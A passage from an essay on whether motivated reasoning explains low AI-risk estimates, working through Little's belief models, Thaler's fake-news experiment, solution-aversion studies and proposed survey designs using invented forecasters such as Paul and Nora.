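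In Little's model, a person's wish about one thing can also change their belief about another thing they have no wish about. Little's example is a newspaper reader who likes a politician and reads that she abused her office for private gain. The reader doesn't care about the newspaper, but it's much easier to believe that the politician is honest and the newspaper is biased than that she is honest and the newspaper is reliable. So the reader decides that the newspaper is biased. Little calls the belief about the politician a core belief and the belief about the newspaper an auxiliary one.

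If the uncertainty about both beliefs follows a bell curve, the distortions are simple:

distortion of the core belief = v′ × its variance

distortion of the auxiliary belief = v′ × its covariance with the core belief

Here v′ is the strength of the wish, or how much the person gains by moving the core belief slightly further. The variance measures how uncertain the core belief is given the evidence, so a wish has more effect where people know less. The covariance measures how closely the two beliefs are related. If they are unrelated, it is zero and the wish does not change the auxiliary belief.

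Little doesn't discuss AI, but the model fits Paul if catastrophe is his core belief and he doesn't care about AGI for its own sake. Suppose that a neutral reading of the evidence gives AGI a 40% chance and catastrophe a 25% chance if AGI arrives, and that weaker AI is harmless. The risk is then 10%. Suppose also that Paul's wish to dismiss the risk cuts his estimate of it tenfold, to 1%. The risk is the product of the two chances, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, and Little's formulas can be applied to that sum. If Paul's uncertainty about AGI's arrival is independent of his uncertainty about its danger, each logarithm's covariance with the sum is its own variance. On the log scale, the two estimates therefore share the tenfold cut in proportion to those variances.

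| Paul's uncertainty (variance, on a log scale) | AGI | Catastrophe if AGI arrives | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wish, neutral reading | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Equal for both | 13% | 8% | 1% |
| 1.5 times as large for AGI's arrival | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 9 times as large for AGI's arrival | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| 9 times as large for AGI's danger | 32% | 3% | 1% |

The strength of the wish and the total uncertainty are the same in the last four rows. In the third row Paul arrives at exactly Nora's numbers. In the last row he hardly lowers his AGI forecast at all. The premise that gives way is the one that the evidence leaves most open, so a wish to dismiss the risk leads to a low capability forecast only in people who are fairly unsure about capability. (The percentages are approximate, because a bell curve on a log scale would allow probabilities above 100%.)

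According to Little's formulas, Paul's risk estimate would still be 1% if he had judged the risk as a whole and never thought about AGI separately. In the model, his wish to dismiss the risk determines that estimate, and his AGI forecast falls to make it more believable. Paul may still sincerely say that his 1% comes from his doubts about AGI.

Little built the model to tie together known results, not to test it against rivals, and he takes people's wishes as given. He also grants that it can be hard to tell a wish from an unusual prior. He mentions that paying Americans for correct answers about political facts narrowed the gap between the parties, although the answers did not become much more accurate. The formula predicts this if both sides know little and want different things to be true, because the payment gives plausibility more weight. Another possible explanation is that people who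 weren't paid for correct answers were only saying what suited their party. A similar test on AGI would be difficult because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet.

Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, models belief as an unconscious bet, in which the value of accepting a claim depends on both whether it is true and how pleasant it is. In one example, a person thinks dramatic climate change has a 20% chance of being real. Accepting it is worth 10 to them if it is real and 2 if it isn't, which averages 3.6 (10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8). If rejecting it is worth only 2 on average, they will believe in climate change despite giving it only a 20% chance. The head of an oil company would lose more by accepting it if it were false, and so is more likely to reject it. Motives can also raise both capability forecasts and risk estimates, as when someone who dreads overlooking a real danger accepts on thin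 evidence that AGI is near and will be catastrophic.

Rigoli finds the evidence for motivated reasoning compelling but says the debate is far from settled, and he lists Hahn and Harris among the sceptics. Kunda recalls that critics in the 1970s could already explain every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning without any motive, because people's prior beliefs might have made self-serving conclusions seem more plausible to them.

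### Disliking the remedy

The experiment closest to Paul's situation concerns climate change. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, proposed that people sometimes deny a problem because they dislike what others want to do about it. In one of their four studies, participants read about scientists' forecasts of warming and a possible remedy, then said whether they believed the world would warm that much. IFLScience reports that 22% of the Republican participants believed the forecast when the remedy was taxation or regulation, compared with 55% when it was new technology promoted through the free market.

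The remedy has no bearing on how much carbon dioxide warms the planet, as Campbell pointed out in a press release from Duke University (2014). He added that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem." The last of the studies was about crime and tested people on the other side of politics. Supporters of gun control became more sceptical about the problem when the solution conflicted with their views. Since both sides did this, the result is hard to attribute to something specific to conservatives or to climate science.

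Many proposed remedies for AI risk would restrict companies, for example by licensing large models or limiting the computing power used to train them. Someone who hates regulation therefore has the same sort of reason to doubt the danger of AI as the Republicans in Campbell and Kay's study had to doubt global warming. But Campbell and Kay asked about the problem itself, not the separate premises that lead to it, so their results don't show whether someone who dislikes AI regulation would start to doubt that AGI will arrive or that it would be dangerous.

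Distrust of the source could also explain the result, without any wish to dismiss the risk. A Republican who reads a warming forecast next to a proposal for a carbon tax might infer, perhaps mistakenly, that the forecast comes from political opponents, and so trust it less. To rule out this explanation, an experimenter would need to hold the apparent source constant, for example by having the same Republican senator present both remedies.

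Other research on climate opinion is mixed. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, the researcher Graham Dixon described a later study in which telling people about the scientific consensus didn't seem to matter much. He thought it necessary to address the free-market beliefs behind conservatives' doubts, which fits Campbell and Kay's account. Earlier research had suggested that conservatives warm to environmental appeals that draw on values such as patriotism. But according to FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, Voit and colleagues repeated this work in 2026 and found that such appeals did not bring liberals and conservatives closer together. Their study varied the moral language and not the remedy, so it isn't a failed replication of solution aversion, but it suggests caution about treating a single striking result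 on climate messages as settled.

None of these experiments was about AI, but Campbell and Kay's design could easily be adapted to it. An experimenter could show everyone the same evidence about AI progress, then tell half of them that the likely response is a ban on training larger models and the other half that it is public funding for safety research. Everyone would then estimate the probability of AGI by 2040 and the probability of catastrophe if it arrives by then. If people who dislike regulation gave AGI a lower probability after reading about the ban, that would be direct evidence for the step Paul took. If they lowered only the probability of catastrophe, they would be dismissing the danger without lowering their capability forecasts.

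### Liking a technology and reaching a verdict

People's feelings about a technology can also distort their judgment of its risks. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and colleagues (2000) gave people passages about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives that described only the benefits or only the risks. People who read that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of the risks, which the passage hadn't mentioned, and information about risks had a similar effect on judgments of benefits. In another experiment, people who had to answer quickly showed a stronger inverse relationship between their judgments of risk and benefit. The researchers proposed that people base both judgments on a general good or bad feeling about the technology.

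The affect heuristic counts against the motivated account of AI scepticism. The benefits of AI depend largely on its capability, so the heuristic predicts that people who like AI will expect it to be both very useful and fairly safe, while people who dislike it will think it overhyped and dangerous. Some people do hold each of these combinations of views, and the heuristic explains them well. But if it were the main influence on people's opinions, high capability forecasts would go with low risk estimates, which is the opposite of the usual correlation.

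Another set of experiments more closely resembles Paul's lowered forecast, and involves no obvious wish. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, asked people to judge a fictional libel case in which a software company had collapsed and was suing an investor who had posted a warning about it on an internet message board. Some of the arguments depended on general questions, such as whether a message board is more like a newspaper or a telephone network. Participants gave their opinions on these questions before they knew about the case, and again after reaching a verdict. By then their opinions had shifted to support the verdict they had chosen. For example, people who sided with the company had moved towards the newspaper comparison, and also towards the company's position on questions unrelated to newspapers. Later experiments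 by Simon, Holyoak and colleagues found that the shift began before people committed to a verdict.

Psychologists call these coherence shifts. "Coherence" here means that all of a person's opinions favour the same side, which is much more than the rules of probability require. Those rules allow someone to think that AGI is near and would be hard to control, but that governments will prevent a catastrophe. After a coherence shift, that person's three opinions would be more likely to all point towards danger or all towards safety. This could explain the cluster of hopeful opinions that Ezra Karger noticed among the less concerned forecasters in the 2022 tournament.

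The participants in the libel experiments had no stake in the company or the investor. So if Paul decided that the risk was low and his AGI forecast then fell, that wouldn't show that he wanted the risk to be low. He might have decided this for some other reason, perhaps a bad one, and then adjusted his other opinions to match.

### Which motives, and in whom

Dislike of regulation is the motive with the most direct experimental support, which comes from Campbell and Kay. Fear has some support too, since people in the saliva experiment were resisting unpleasant news about their health. But a medical result that arrives within minutes is very different from the possibility of extinction in 2060, which many people can ignore without doubting that it could happen. Fear can also make people pay more attention to a danger.

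Professional identity is also a plausible motive, though the evidence for it is less specific. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) review research on what triggers motivated reasoning and think the best single candidate is how central a belief is to a person's identity. Even someone who doubts a study about the harms of coffee may be defending their identity as a coffee drinker as well as their enjoyment of coffee. They say this needs more testing, and that researchers seldom work out which of several possible motives is operating. Professional identity could bias people's views of AI in different directions. A linguist who has argued for decades that neural networks can't understand language has a reason to doubt that they will lead to AGI, while an engineer who has spent decades building them has a reason to think they will work and do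 no harm.

Some people may reject the warnings because they dislike those who give them. Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, describes how this can escalate. Members of one group notice that a rival group is being closed-minded and resent it, the rivals resent them in turn, and the argument becomes a contest over which group is more honest and intelligent. By then, both have an incentive to deny any evidence that helps the other. The AI debate has some of these features. One of the podcast arguments that Koçak and colleagues collected is that researchers and institutions are in denial because the risks are unsettling. Another, from a single speaker, is that talk of extinction reflects the status anxiety of prominent men who are used to being the smartest person around. The fact that people make these accusations isn't evidence that they are true, but it does suggest that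 parts of the debate are already about the character of the participants.

Field attributes low concern to ignorance, which is an alternative to all of these motives. Someone who has been too busy to read the arguments can be unconcerned without wanting to dismiss them.

Money is probably the motive people suspect first, and its effect varies by company. The oil executive in Rigoli's example can deny climate change without damaging his business, because oil's effect on the climate isn't why customers buy it. A company that tells investors it is about to build AGI can't easily say that AGI is decades away. Its staff also see what their latest systems can do, so they have less room than outsiders to doubt AI's capabilities. Their situation is roughly the one in the last row of the table, where most of the distortion falls on the conditional risk. If they want to dismiss the danger, the natural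 way is to say that AGI is coming and that they know how to make it safe. Paul also sells AI, but his product is ordinary software, so he can tell customers that it handles invoices very well and won't lead to anything like AGI.

Motivated reasoning therefore predicts the usual correlation only among people who are free to doubt AI's capability, such as academics in rival fields, political commentators and people like Paul. If staff of companies trying to build AGI wish to dismiss the risk, they should combine high capability forecasts with low risk estimates, so including them in a survey would weaken the correlation. Field's comparison of industry respondents with academics slightly supports this, but it includes only about eighteen people from industry, and that category covers many companies not trying to build AGI.

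## Why reactions to evidence do not by themselves reveal a motive

Little (2021), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, argued that on a natural model of motivated belief, the way people respond to information can't show whether they have a directional motive. Many studies of political belief rely on this kind of test. For Nora and Paul, the test would be to show them the same evidence, such as a new AI system doing something both had thought was decades away, and see whether Nora raises her forecast while Paul finds an excuse not to.

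### A wish that acts like a prior

A Bayesian revises beliefs by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the new evidence. Little showed that anyone whose beliefs mix accuracy and directional motives in the way he describes has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", a hypothetical person with no directional motive who would hold exactly the same beliefs after seeing any evidence. The two differ only in their priors.

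The reason can be seen from the formula in Little's earlier article, which adds the logarithm of a conclusion's plausibility to the value of holding it. If we undo the logarithm and apply Bayes' rule, the weight a person gives to each conclusion θ after seeing evidence s is proportional to

f(s|θ) × f(θ) × e^v(θ)

The first factor is the likelihood, f(θ) is the prior, and e^v(θ) is the wish, which is larger for conclusions the person likes. Only the likelihood involves the evidence. We can therefore multiply the prior by the wish, rescale the result so that it adds up to 100%, and treat it as a new prior. Someone with that prior and no wish would multiply it by the same likelihoods and end up with the same beliefs.

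Suppose Paul would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050, or odds of 2 to 3, if he had no wish to dismiss the risk. That wish divides his odds by six, to 1 to 9, so he says 10%. Nora also says 10%, because of her years with robots. They agree on how much each piece of news should change the odds.

| News | Change in the odds of AGI | Paul without his wish | Paul | Nora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 40% | 10% | 10% |
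| A much-promised system fails | halved | 25% | 5% | 5% |
| A system does well on a hard new test | 3 times higher | 67% | 25% | 25% |
| A system runs a year-long research project alone | 27 times higher | 95% | 75% | 75% |

If all three things happen, in any order, Paul and Nora both reach 82%. They are also both at 25% after the hard test, so Paul's low figure at that point doesn't justify calling him stubborn. Nor does his large move after the research project justify calling him open-minded, because his wish is still dividing the odds by six.

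Little concludes that comparing how people with different priors or party loyalties respond to information doesn't help detect directional motives, even when researchers ask about several related beliefs or follow people over time. So if superforecasters reacted less than AI experts to the same news about AI, the difference alone couldn't show that either group had a motive. In their own defence, a sceptic might point out that a reasonable person with a low prior would have reacted exactly as they did, and a worried person could say the same about a high prior. According to Little, this isn't meaningful evidence that they had no motive.

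The equivalence assumes that the wish attaches to conclusions rather than to particular pieces of evidence, and that its strength stays the same as evidence comes in. It also assumes that the motivated person and the unmotivated equivalent agree about how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. If Paul's wish grows when he feels criticised, or makes him skip an article that Nora reads, a different prior may no longer reproduce his beliefs. Because the result covers only people whose wishes stay fixed, an experimenter can also get evidence about motive by changing the wish. The result guarantees that a suitable prior exists, but not that anyone has a good reason for holding it.

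Little's CV (2025) lists an article with a more hopeful title, *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning from Bayesian Updating*, as forthcoming in *Political Behavior*. It is probably the published version of the 2021 preprint.

How someone reached a conclusion can also be informative. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), which is about AI systems that analyse evidence, compares two analysts who read the same reports of election irregularities and reach the same conclusion. One starts with a strong prior and updates it objectively, while the other searches for evidence that supports a favoured outcome. The paper recommends examining the intermediate steps of the analysis. For Paul, that would mean knowing what he searched for and which articles he closed after the first paragraph, but surveys don't collect this information.

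### When distrust is reasonable

In the table, Paul's wish divides the odds once, however much news he reads. But in the earlier story, he questioned each impressive result and accepted each failure. Suppose his wish halves the odds again with every piece of news. A test result that should triple the odds of AGI then raises them by only half, and a failure that should halve the odds cuts them to a quarter of what they were.

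A different prior can't produce this pattern, but distrust of AI companies can. Someone with no preferred conclusion might think that these companies exaggerate their successes and admit failures only when they have to, and so give good results little weight and take failures seriously. In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) make the more general point that even if we know what a person believed before and after some news, we can't tell whether they followed Bayes' rule unless we know the true likelihood of the news under each hypothesis.

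Differences in trust can greatly affect how people respond to the same evidence. Suppose a company announces that its new system can do a month of a software engineer's work unaided. Anna and Ben both thought beforehand that there was a 20% chance the company had such a system, and both think a company with one would announce it 90% of the time. Anna thinks a company without one would make the same announcement 10% of the time, and Ben thinks 60%. By Bayes' rule, Anna should now be 69% confident in the claim and Ben 27%. Neither has made a mistake, and they should be arguing about how often companies exaggerate.

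People can also learn about the source from the claim itself. Suppose a company is equally likely to be careful or boastful. A careful company announces this ability only if it has it, and a boastful one announces it regardless. After the announcement, a sceptic who gave the claim a 5% chance should raise that to about 10% and give the company only a 5% chance of being careful. A believer who gave the claim 60% should go up to 75% and give the company a 38% chance of being careful. The announcement has widened the gap between them from 55 points to about 65, and to the believer, the sceptic now seems to distrust the company because its claim is unwelcome.

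*Reasoning about climate change* argues that when new evidence conflicts with a sceptic's prior beliefs, it can be more rational for the sceptic to conclude that the source is unreliable than that much of what they believe about the subject is wrong. So a link between political identity and people's judgments is not positive evidence of a political motive if it disappears once researchers control for prior beliefs. In research on climate change, better reasoners seemed to show more partisan bias, but the correlation vanished when researchers controlled for prior beliefs about the climate. People who reflected more were giving more weight to what they already believed.

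Much of the evidence that political motives cause climate scepticism has the same weakness. Conservatives and liberals may respond differently to a report on warming because they trust different scientists and journalists, even if both want accurate beliefs. Many of the studies therefore can't detect the motive, but that doesn't show it is rare.

People have an ordinary reason to doubt AI companies' announcements, because the companies need investors and customers. Someone who thinks the companies play down danger should also discount their reassuring safety reports. In both cases, it would help to see how the person reacts to a source they have no such reason to distrust. If Paul says he ignores test results because companies choose the tests, a similar result from an industry critic's own test should affect him more. If it doesn't, distrust of companies can't be the whole explanation. But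 even if distrust explains his reactions, he may have adopted it to protect another belief, like the newspaper reader in Little's earlier example.

Several other reactions that look like bias are compatible with Bayes' rule, or at least occur without a motive. People who react only slightly to AI progress may be showing ordinary caution, as people did when judging coloured chips in the experiments Hahn and Harris describe. Most people can also be right to rate their own risk as below average. If a tenth of people have a 41% chance of a disease because of their family history, and everyone else has a 1% chance, the average is 5%, and nine in ten people are correct to say their risk is lower than that.

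The reaction that would most strongly suggest motivated reasoning is a backfire, in which evidence for a claim makes someone believe it less. Backfires seem to be uncommon in studies that look for them, and even a backfire could be rational. If Ben thought that companies announce breakthroughs mainly when their research has stalled and they need money, he should take an announcement as a sign of slower progress.

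### Thaler's experiment

The economist Michael Thaler avoided the problems of differing priors and differing trust by giving people news from which they should learn nothing. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler 2020) describes an experiment in which Americans answered factual questions with numerical answers. One question was about the murder and manslaughter rate, which had been 54 per million in 2008, before Barack Obama became president. Participants had to guess the 2016 rate by giving the median of their beliefs, the number they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below.

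They then saw a message saying that the answer was either greater or less than their guess. The message came from one of two sources, picked at random, and participants weren't told which. "True News" always sent a true message, and "Fake News" always sent a false one. Participants rated the chance that the message came from True News on a scale from 0 in 10 to 10 in 10.

A participant whose guess was 50 thinks the rate is equally likely to be above or below 50. True News sends the message "greater than 50" if the rate is above 50, and Fake News sends it if the rate is below 50. She should therefore consider each source equally likely to send that message, so receiving it gives her no evidence about which source it came from. The same applies to "less than 50". She may have reasons to think that one source is more common, but those apply equally to both messages. A Bayesian should trust the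 two messages equally, whether her guess was 20 or 200. If Republicans find "greater than" more believable and Democrats find "less than" more believable, a difference in priors can't explain it.

Thaler ran the experiment in June 2018 on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Of the 1,300 people who finished, 987 passed checks on attention and comprehension, and the main analysis used the 897 who preferred one party to the other. More than two thirds of those 897 preferred the Democrats. The nine political topics included the effects of refugees on crime in Germany, racial discrimination in hiring, gun laws, and scientists' views on climate change. Participants also judged their own performance and answered three neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States. Better guesses and more accurate ratings raised participants' chance of winning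 a $10 bonus.

On the political topics, participants thought messages that suited their party were 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't. The difference was statistically significant on eight of the nine topics, and larger among stronger partisans. Participants trusted messages on neutral topics about 4 points less than political messages that suited their party and 5 points more than those that didn't. They also trusted flattering messages about their own performance more than unflattering ones.

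More surprisingly, people trusted Fake News about 6 points more than True News on political topics, though not on neutral ones. Fake News always points people further in the direction of their error, so someone whose guess is too high reads that the answer is even higher. People would welcome such messages if their past wishes had helped to cause their errors. Thaler asked half the participants to guess again after seeing the message, and they were more likely to follow it if it suited their party.

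A preregistered replication in July 2019, with 982 people who preferred one party over the other, found the same pattern but a smaller effect. Agreeable messages gained 7 points on questions with the original wording and 3.5 points on new or reworded political questions. The effects for Obama and crime, gender, and the media were no longer individually significant.

### Objections to Thaler's interpretation

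The test relies on people reporting their median, and many people don't know what a median is. Reporting an average instead would affect the results only if their beliefs were lopsided. About a third of the guesses on political questions were exactly halfway between the participant's own upper and lower bounds, which suggests those beliefs weren't lopsided, and the effect was about as large for these guesses. Participants might also have given false guesses to make the next page easier, but they scored about the same in the first round, when they didn't yet know there would be a next page, as in later rounds.

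Some participants may have thought that "Fake News" meant a source hostile to their party. This would have given them a reason to trust agreeable messages, because a hostile source would rarely send them. Thaler argues that these participants should also have revised their guesses more after an agreeable message than after a disagreeable one they trusted equally, and he finds no sign of this. He admits that the data are too imprecise to rule out that some participants understood the term this way.

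Thaler finds it harder to exclude the objection that people guess carelessly and then think again when the message appears. If thinking harder moves a Republican towards a more Republican answer, that answer will seem more likely to be true even if they have no motive to believe it. Participants spent almost the same time on agreeable messages (14.6 seconds) as on disagreeable ones (14.8 seconds). This suggests that they did not think harder about one kind, but a few more seconds of thought could still bring either party's supporters closer to their usual opinions.

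Little's result also implies that the test can miss some motives. Suppose a wish has already moved someone's median and has no further effect. Their beliefs now match those of their Fully Bayesian Equivalent, who would trust both messages equally, so they will too. Thaler's participants did not trust them equally, which suggests that their wishes were acting again when the message arrived. He mentions another economist's model in which wishes affect priors but not updating. His experiment would miss motives of that kind, so equal trust doesn't rule out a motive, although a gap in trust is evidence of one.

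In *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, Thaler (2020) tested whether people prefer to believe that the world is going well. Over 1,500 people answered questions on subjects such as infant mortality and how many children survive leukaemia. They rated good news 0.2 points less likely to be true than bad news, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The same study found that people rated news that suited their party 5.3 points more likely to be true than news that didn't, and flattering news about their own performance 8.5 points more likely to be true than unflattering news.

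Thaler's participants were not overly willing to believe that more children survive cancer, though that would be a pleasant thing to believe. This is some evidence against the theory that people doubt AGI because extinction is an unpleasant thought. The result fits better with motives tied to identity or reputation, such as a linguist's pride in an old argument or Paul's wish to seem level-headed. But Thaler deliberately chose facts that mattered little to the participants' own lives, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill the people judging the risk, so fear for themselves could still be a motive.

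### An AI version of the test

Suppose a respondent thinks AGI is as likely to arrive before 2060 as after it, counting "never" as after. A researcher tells her either "AGI will arrive before 2060" or "AGI will not arrive before 2060", and explains that the message comes from a source that is either always right or always wrong. As with the murder rate, neither message should change her opinion of the source. The same would be true if her median were 2035 or 2150 and the messages used that year instead. Her views on AI companies don't matter because no company is involved. If sceptics trusted the "will not arrive" message more, this would be evidence that they wanted AGI to be far off, and if worried people trusted the "will arrive" message more, it would be evidence that they had a motive in the other direction.

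The researcher doesn't know when AGI will arrive, so she can't send true messages or pay people for accuracy. She could ask respondents to imagine the two sources, but they may not react to imagined news as they would to real news. It would be better to use facts she knows and they don't, such as the median AGI date in an unpublished survey of AI researchers, or the latest system's score on an obscure test. Respondents would give their median for that number, so the study could also include people who think AGI will probably never arrive and therefore have no median date. However, a wish might distort someone's forecast for 2060 without affecting their guess about a test score.

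A gap in trust wouldn't show which motive produced it, either. Sceptics might prefer a late date because they want to dismiss the risk, fear for their jobs, or have said in public that AGI is far away. Asking about several abilities could help distinguish between motives. A linguist's pride should mostly affect answers about language, while a wish to dismiss catastrophe should have the most effect on answers about abilities that make a catastrophe seem closer, such as working for weeks without supervision.

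The study would also need to be large. Thaler estimated his 9-point gap from 7,902 ratings, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.6 points. Field's survey of AI experts had 111 respondents. With one rating from each of them, the standard error would be roughly 5 points, and a 9-point gap could easily go unnoticed.

### Agreeing in advance what the evidence means

Little and Nunnari point out that most real information doesn't show whether the truth is above or below someone's median. Another approach is to ask people what a piece of evidence would mean before it arrives. Suppose Paul gives AGI by 2050 a 10% chance, and says some result would have a 60% chance of happening if AGI were coming by then and a 20% chance if it weren't. The result would triple his odds, so he should move to 25%. If it happens and he moves to only 11%, he has contradicted what he said earlier.

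Such a contradiction doesn't prove a motive. Paul may have learned in the meantime that the answers had leaked into the training data, which would be a good reason to discount the result. His wish could also have influenced the 60% and 20% themselves. But after giving those numbers, he would find it harder to decide that the test had been too easy. His actual reactions to AI progress would be much more informative if someone had asked him beforehand how he would react.

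Researchers can avoid relying on people's own likelihoods by giving them information of known reliability. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) gave Americans noisy but informative signals about whether partisan political claims were true. They measured people's beliefs before and after the signals and compared them with what an unbiased Bayesian would conclude. People who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the Bayesian answer, and there was little evidence that analytic thinking increased political bias. This counts against the idea that clever people are especially good at reasoning towards the conclusions they want, at least when the strength of the evidence is clear, which it rarely is for AGI.

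### Changing the motive and keeping the evidence

Merola reports in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that scholars now mostly agree that a successful test has to manipulate the motive itself, though he argues that nobody had yet done so cleanly. If two randomly chosen groups see the same evidence and only one has a reason to want a particular answer, their priors and their trust in the source should be the same on average. Any difference in their conclusions must come from what the experimenter changed. Varying the proposed remedy, as in the solution aversion experiments, is one way to manipulate the motive if the apparent source stays the same.

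Money is a simple way to create a motive. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) uses a setting in which each state of the world has a payoff and several models can explain the same information. A Bayesian would average over the models, but some people pick a single one, and a motive may lead them to switch to a different one. For example, if an AI system solves a hard problem, Paul might drop the theory that chatbots can't reason and adopt the theory that the problem was never a good test. However, Thaler cites research suggesting that a financial stake may not be enough to produce motivated reasoning, so if an experiment with small payments found none, the result would be hard to interpret.

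Little and Nunnari varied the order in which people received information. The order in which a Bayesian learns two facts shouldn't affect their final belief, but someone who learns what they want to believe before reading the evidence may read it differently. In one experiment, participants saw reasons for or against real American ballot propositions, and learned either beforehand or afterwards which party's politicians had endorsed each proposition. An endorsement from their own party had more than twice the effect of a favourable reason, but the effect was no larger when the endorsement came first. Had the researchers not varied the order, they might have taken the large effect as proof of bias, when participants may simply have thought that their party tended to support good policies.

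The other experiment involved no parties. Little and Nunnari randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition. When participants learned their side only after reading the evidence, those arguing for the proposition were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. When they learned it beforehand, the difference was nearly 12%. Everyone had the same information by the end, so the increase is hard to explain without a motive affecting how they read it. Little and Nunnari speculate that politicians and activists may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters. If so, people who argue about AI in public, on either side, may also be more prone to it than people who answer surveys.

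This design could test the step that Paul took. An experimenter would assign people to argue either that the danger from AI is serious or that it is exaggerated, and give everyone the same evidence about AI progress, none of it about danger. Half would learn their side before reading the evidence and half afterwards, and all of them would then estimate when AGI will arrive. If being assigned to argue that the danger is exaggerated led people to give later dates, and this effect was larger when they knew their side in advance, a motive about risk would have changed a belief about capability. This would show that some people reason as Paul did, but not how many real sceptics do. If the order made no difference, sceptics could still be engaging in motivated reasoning, because a wish that only divides the final odds by six has the same effect in either order.

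In *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, Lilley and Wheaton (2024) told one group a fact relevant to a political opinion and asked for their opinion. They gave another group the same fact as a hypothetical and asked what their opinion would be if it were true. Little and Nunnari report that people changed their opinions less in response to the real fact, especially when it was unfavourable to their side. Lilley and Wheaton attribute this to people having less reason to resist a hypothetical fact. But people who were told the fact was real could disbelieve it, whereas those given the hypothetical were asked to assume it was true, so part of the difference could come from distrust of the experimenters.

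## What the question "suppose AGI arrives by 2035" can show

A hypothetical question can also help separate someone's doubts about AGI from their doubts about its danger. When a sceptic says the chance of catastrophe is tiny, a researcher can ask them to suppose AGI arrives by 2035 and estimate the risk again. If the new estimate is much higher, the first one depended on AGI being far off, and if the new estimate is still tiny, the first one probably didn't.

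Suppose Grace, an invented economist, gives AGI by 2035 a 5% chance and an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 0.5% chance. To be coherent, her estimate of the risk given AGI by 2035 can be at most 10%, which is 0.5% divided by 5%. She could therefore answer 10%, twenty times her original risk estimate, and still be coherent. An answer of 30% would contradict her other estimates, because 30% of 5% is 1.5%, three times the total risk she gave. She could resolve the contradiction by raising that total to 1.5%, cutting her AGI forecast to about 1.7%, or withdrawing the 30%, and the rules of probability don't determine which she should choose.

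The 10% ceiling is generous because it assumes that all of Grace's 0.5% risk comes from AGI arriving by 2035. Suppose she also gives a 45% chance to AGI arriving between 2035 and 2100, with a 1% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe by 2100. That accounts for 0.45 percentage points of her 0.5%, and the remaining 0.05 points allow a risk of at most 1% if AGI arrives by 2035. A researcher who asks only about 2035 will miss contradictions of this kind.

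### Four kinds of answer

| Answer | Without a wish to dismiss the risk | With such a wish |
|---|---|---|
| The risk jumps | Their low estimate depended on doubting AGI | They thought AGI would be dangerous, so they looked for reasons to doubt it |
| The risk stays low, for reasons they gave beforehand | They have a separate view about control or institutions | The wish influenced that view some time ago |
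| The risk stays low, for reasons that appear only now | They had never needed to think about it | They have lost one reason and found another |
| They refuse to suppose it | They find the question unclear or the event impossible | They would rather not say the number |

If someone's low risk estimate comes from honest doubt about AGI, it should jump when they are asked to suppose that AGI arrives. Nora's estimate rises from 1% to 10% when she supposes AGI by 2050, the date she had in mind. But Paul's might also jump, to 50%, since he never found an answer to the problem of control. That would show that his conclusion depends on doubting AGI, not that he came by the doubt honestly, because a high conditional risk would give him a motive to attack the capability forecast. If he had thought AGI harmless, he could have dismissed the risk regardless of when AGI arrived.

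Paul's answer might be no higher than Nora's. In the version of Little's model where the wish lowers his AGI forecast from 40% to 10%, it also lowers his conditional risk estimate from 25% to 10%. Supposing that AGI arrives removes the distortion in his forecast but not the one in his conditional risk estimate, so he and Nora would both answer 10%.

Paul might instead keep his risk estimate at 1%. He used to say that nobody would build AGI, and now he says that companies would test it thoroughly first. If the researcher asks him to suppose that they don't, he says that governments would step in. These shifts are only somewhat more likely under motivated reasoning than under honest doubt, because someone who has always thought AGI remote has had no reason to consider what governments would do about it. The new reasons look more suspicious if they conflict with what he said earlier, for instance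 if he complained last month that governments can't stop spam.

If someone supposes that AGI arrives by 2035 and still gives a low risk estimate, for reasons they had already given, the estimate may be a sincere view about control or institutions. An engineer who has spent her career on nuclear plants may believe that people handle dangerous machines well once they take them seriously. That belief could be wrong, and wishful thinking could have helped form it. But it doesn't depend on AGI being far away, so asking her to defend her timeline would be a waste of time.

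### Learning that AGI arrived, or imagining that something brought it about

"Suppose AGI arrives by 2035" can mean two different things. Eva, Shear and Fitelson (2021), in *Four Approaches to Supposition*, illustrate the difference with the assassination of President Kennedy. If we suppose that Oswald *didn't* shoot Kennedy, we conclude that someone else did, because somebody certainly shot him. If we suppose that Oswald *hadn't* shot Kennedy, we conclude that Kennedy would probably have left Dallas unharmed. The first supposition is about what we would believe if we learned that Oswald was innocent, and the second is about how things would have gone if something had stopped him.

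The learning reading is evidential. Its rule is conditionalization, which gives the ordinary conditional probability by dividing the probability that an outcome and the supposition are both true by the probability of the supposition. The other reading is causal. One rule for it is imaging, proposed by the philosopher David Lewis, which moves the probability of each possible world where the supposition is false to the most similar world where it is true. Evidential and causal decision theory, two rival accounts of rational choice, differ on which kind of supposition people should use when they compare their options.

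*A causal theory of suppositional reasoning* (Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski, 2026) gives the example of Alice, an office worker who thinks there is a 0.5% chance of a fire in her building. The alarm has a 98% chance of going off if there is a fire and a 15% chance if there isn't. Learning that it has gone off should raise her probability of a fire to 3.2%, but if she only supposes that a malfunction set it off, the probability stays at 0.5%. In both cases she gives an evacuation a 98% chance. Learning that the alarm went off changes her beliefs about its causes and its effects, while supposing that something set it off changes only her beliefs about its effects.

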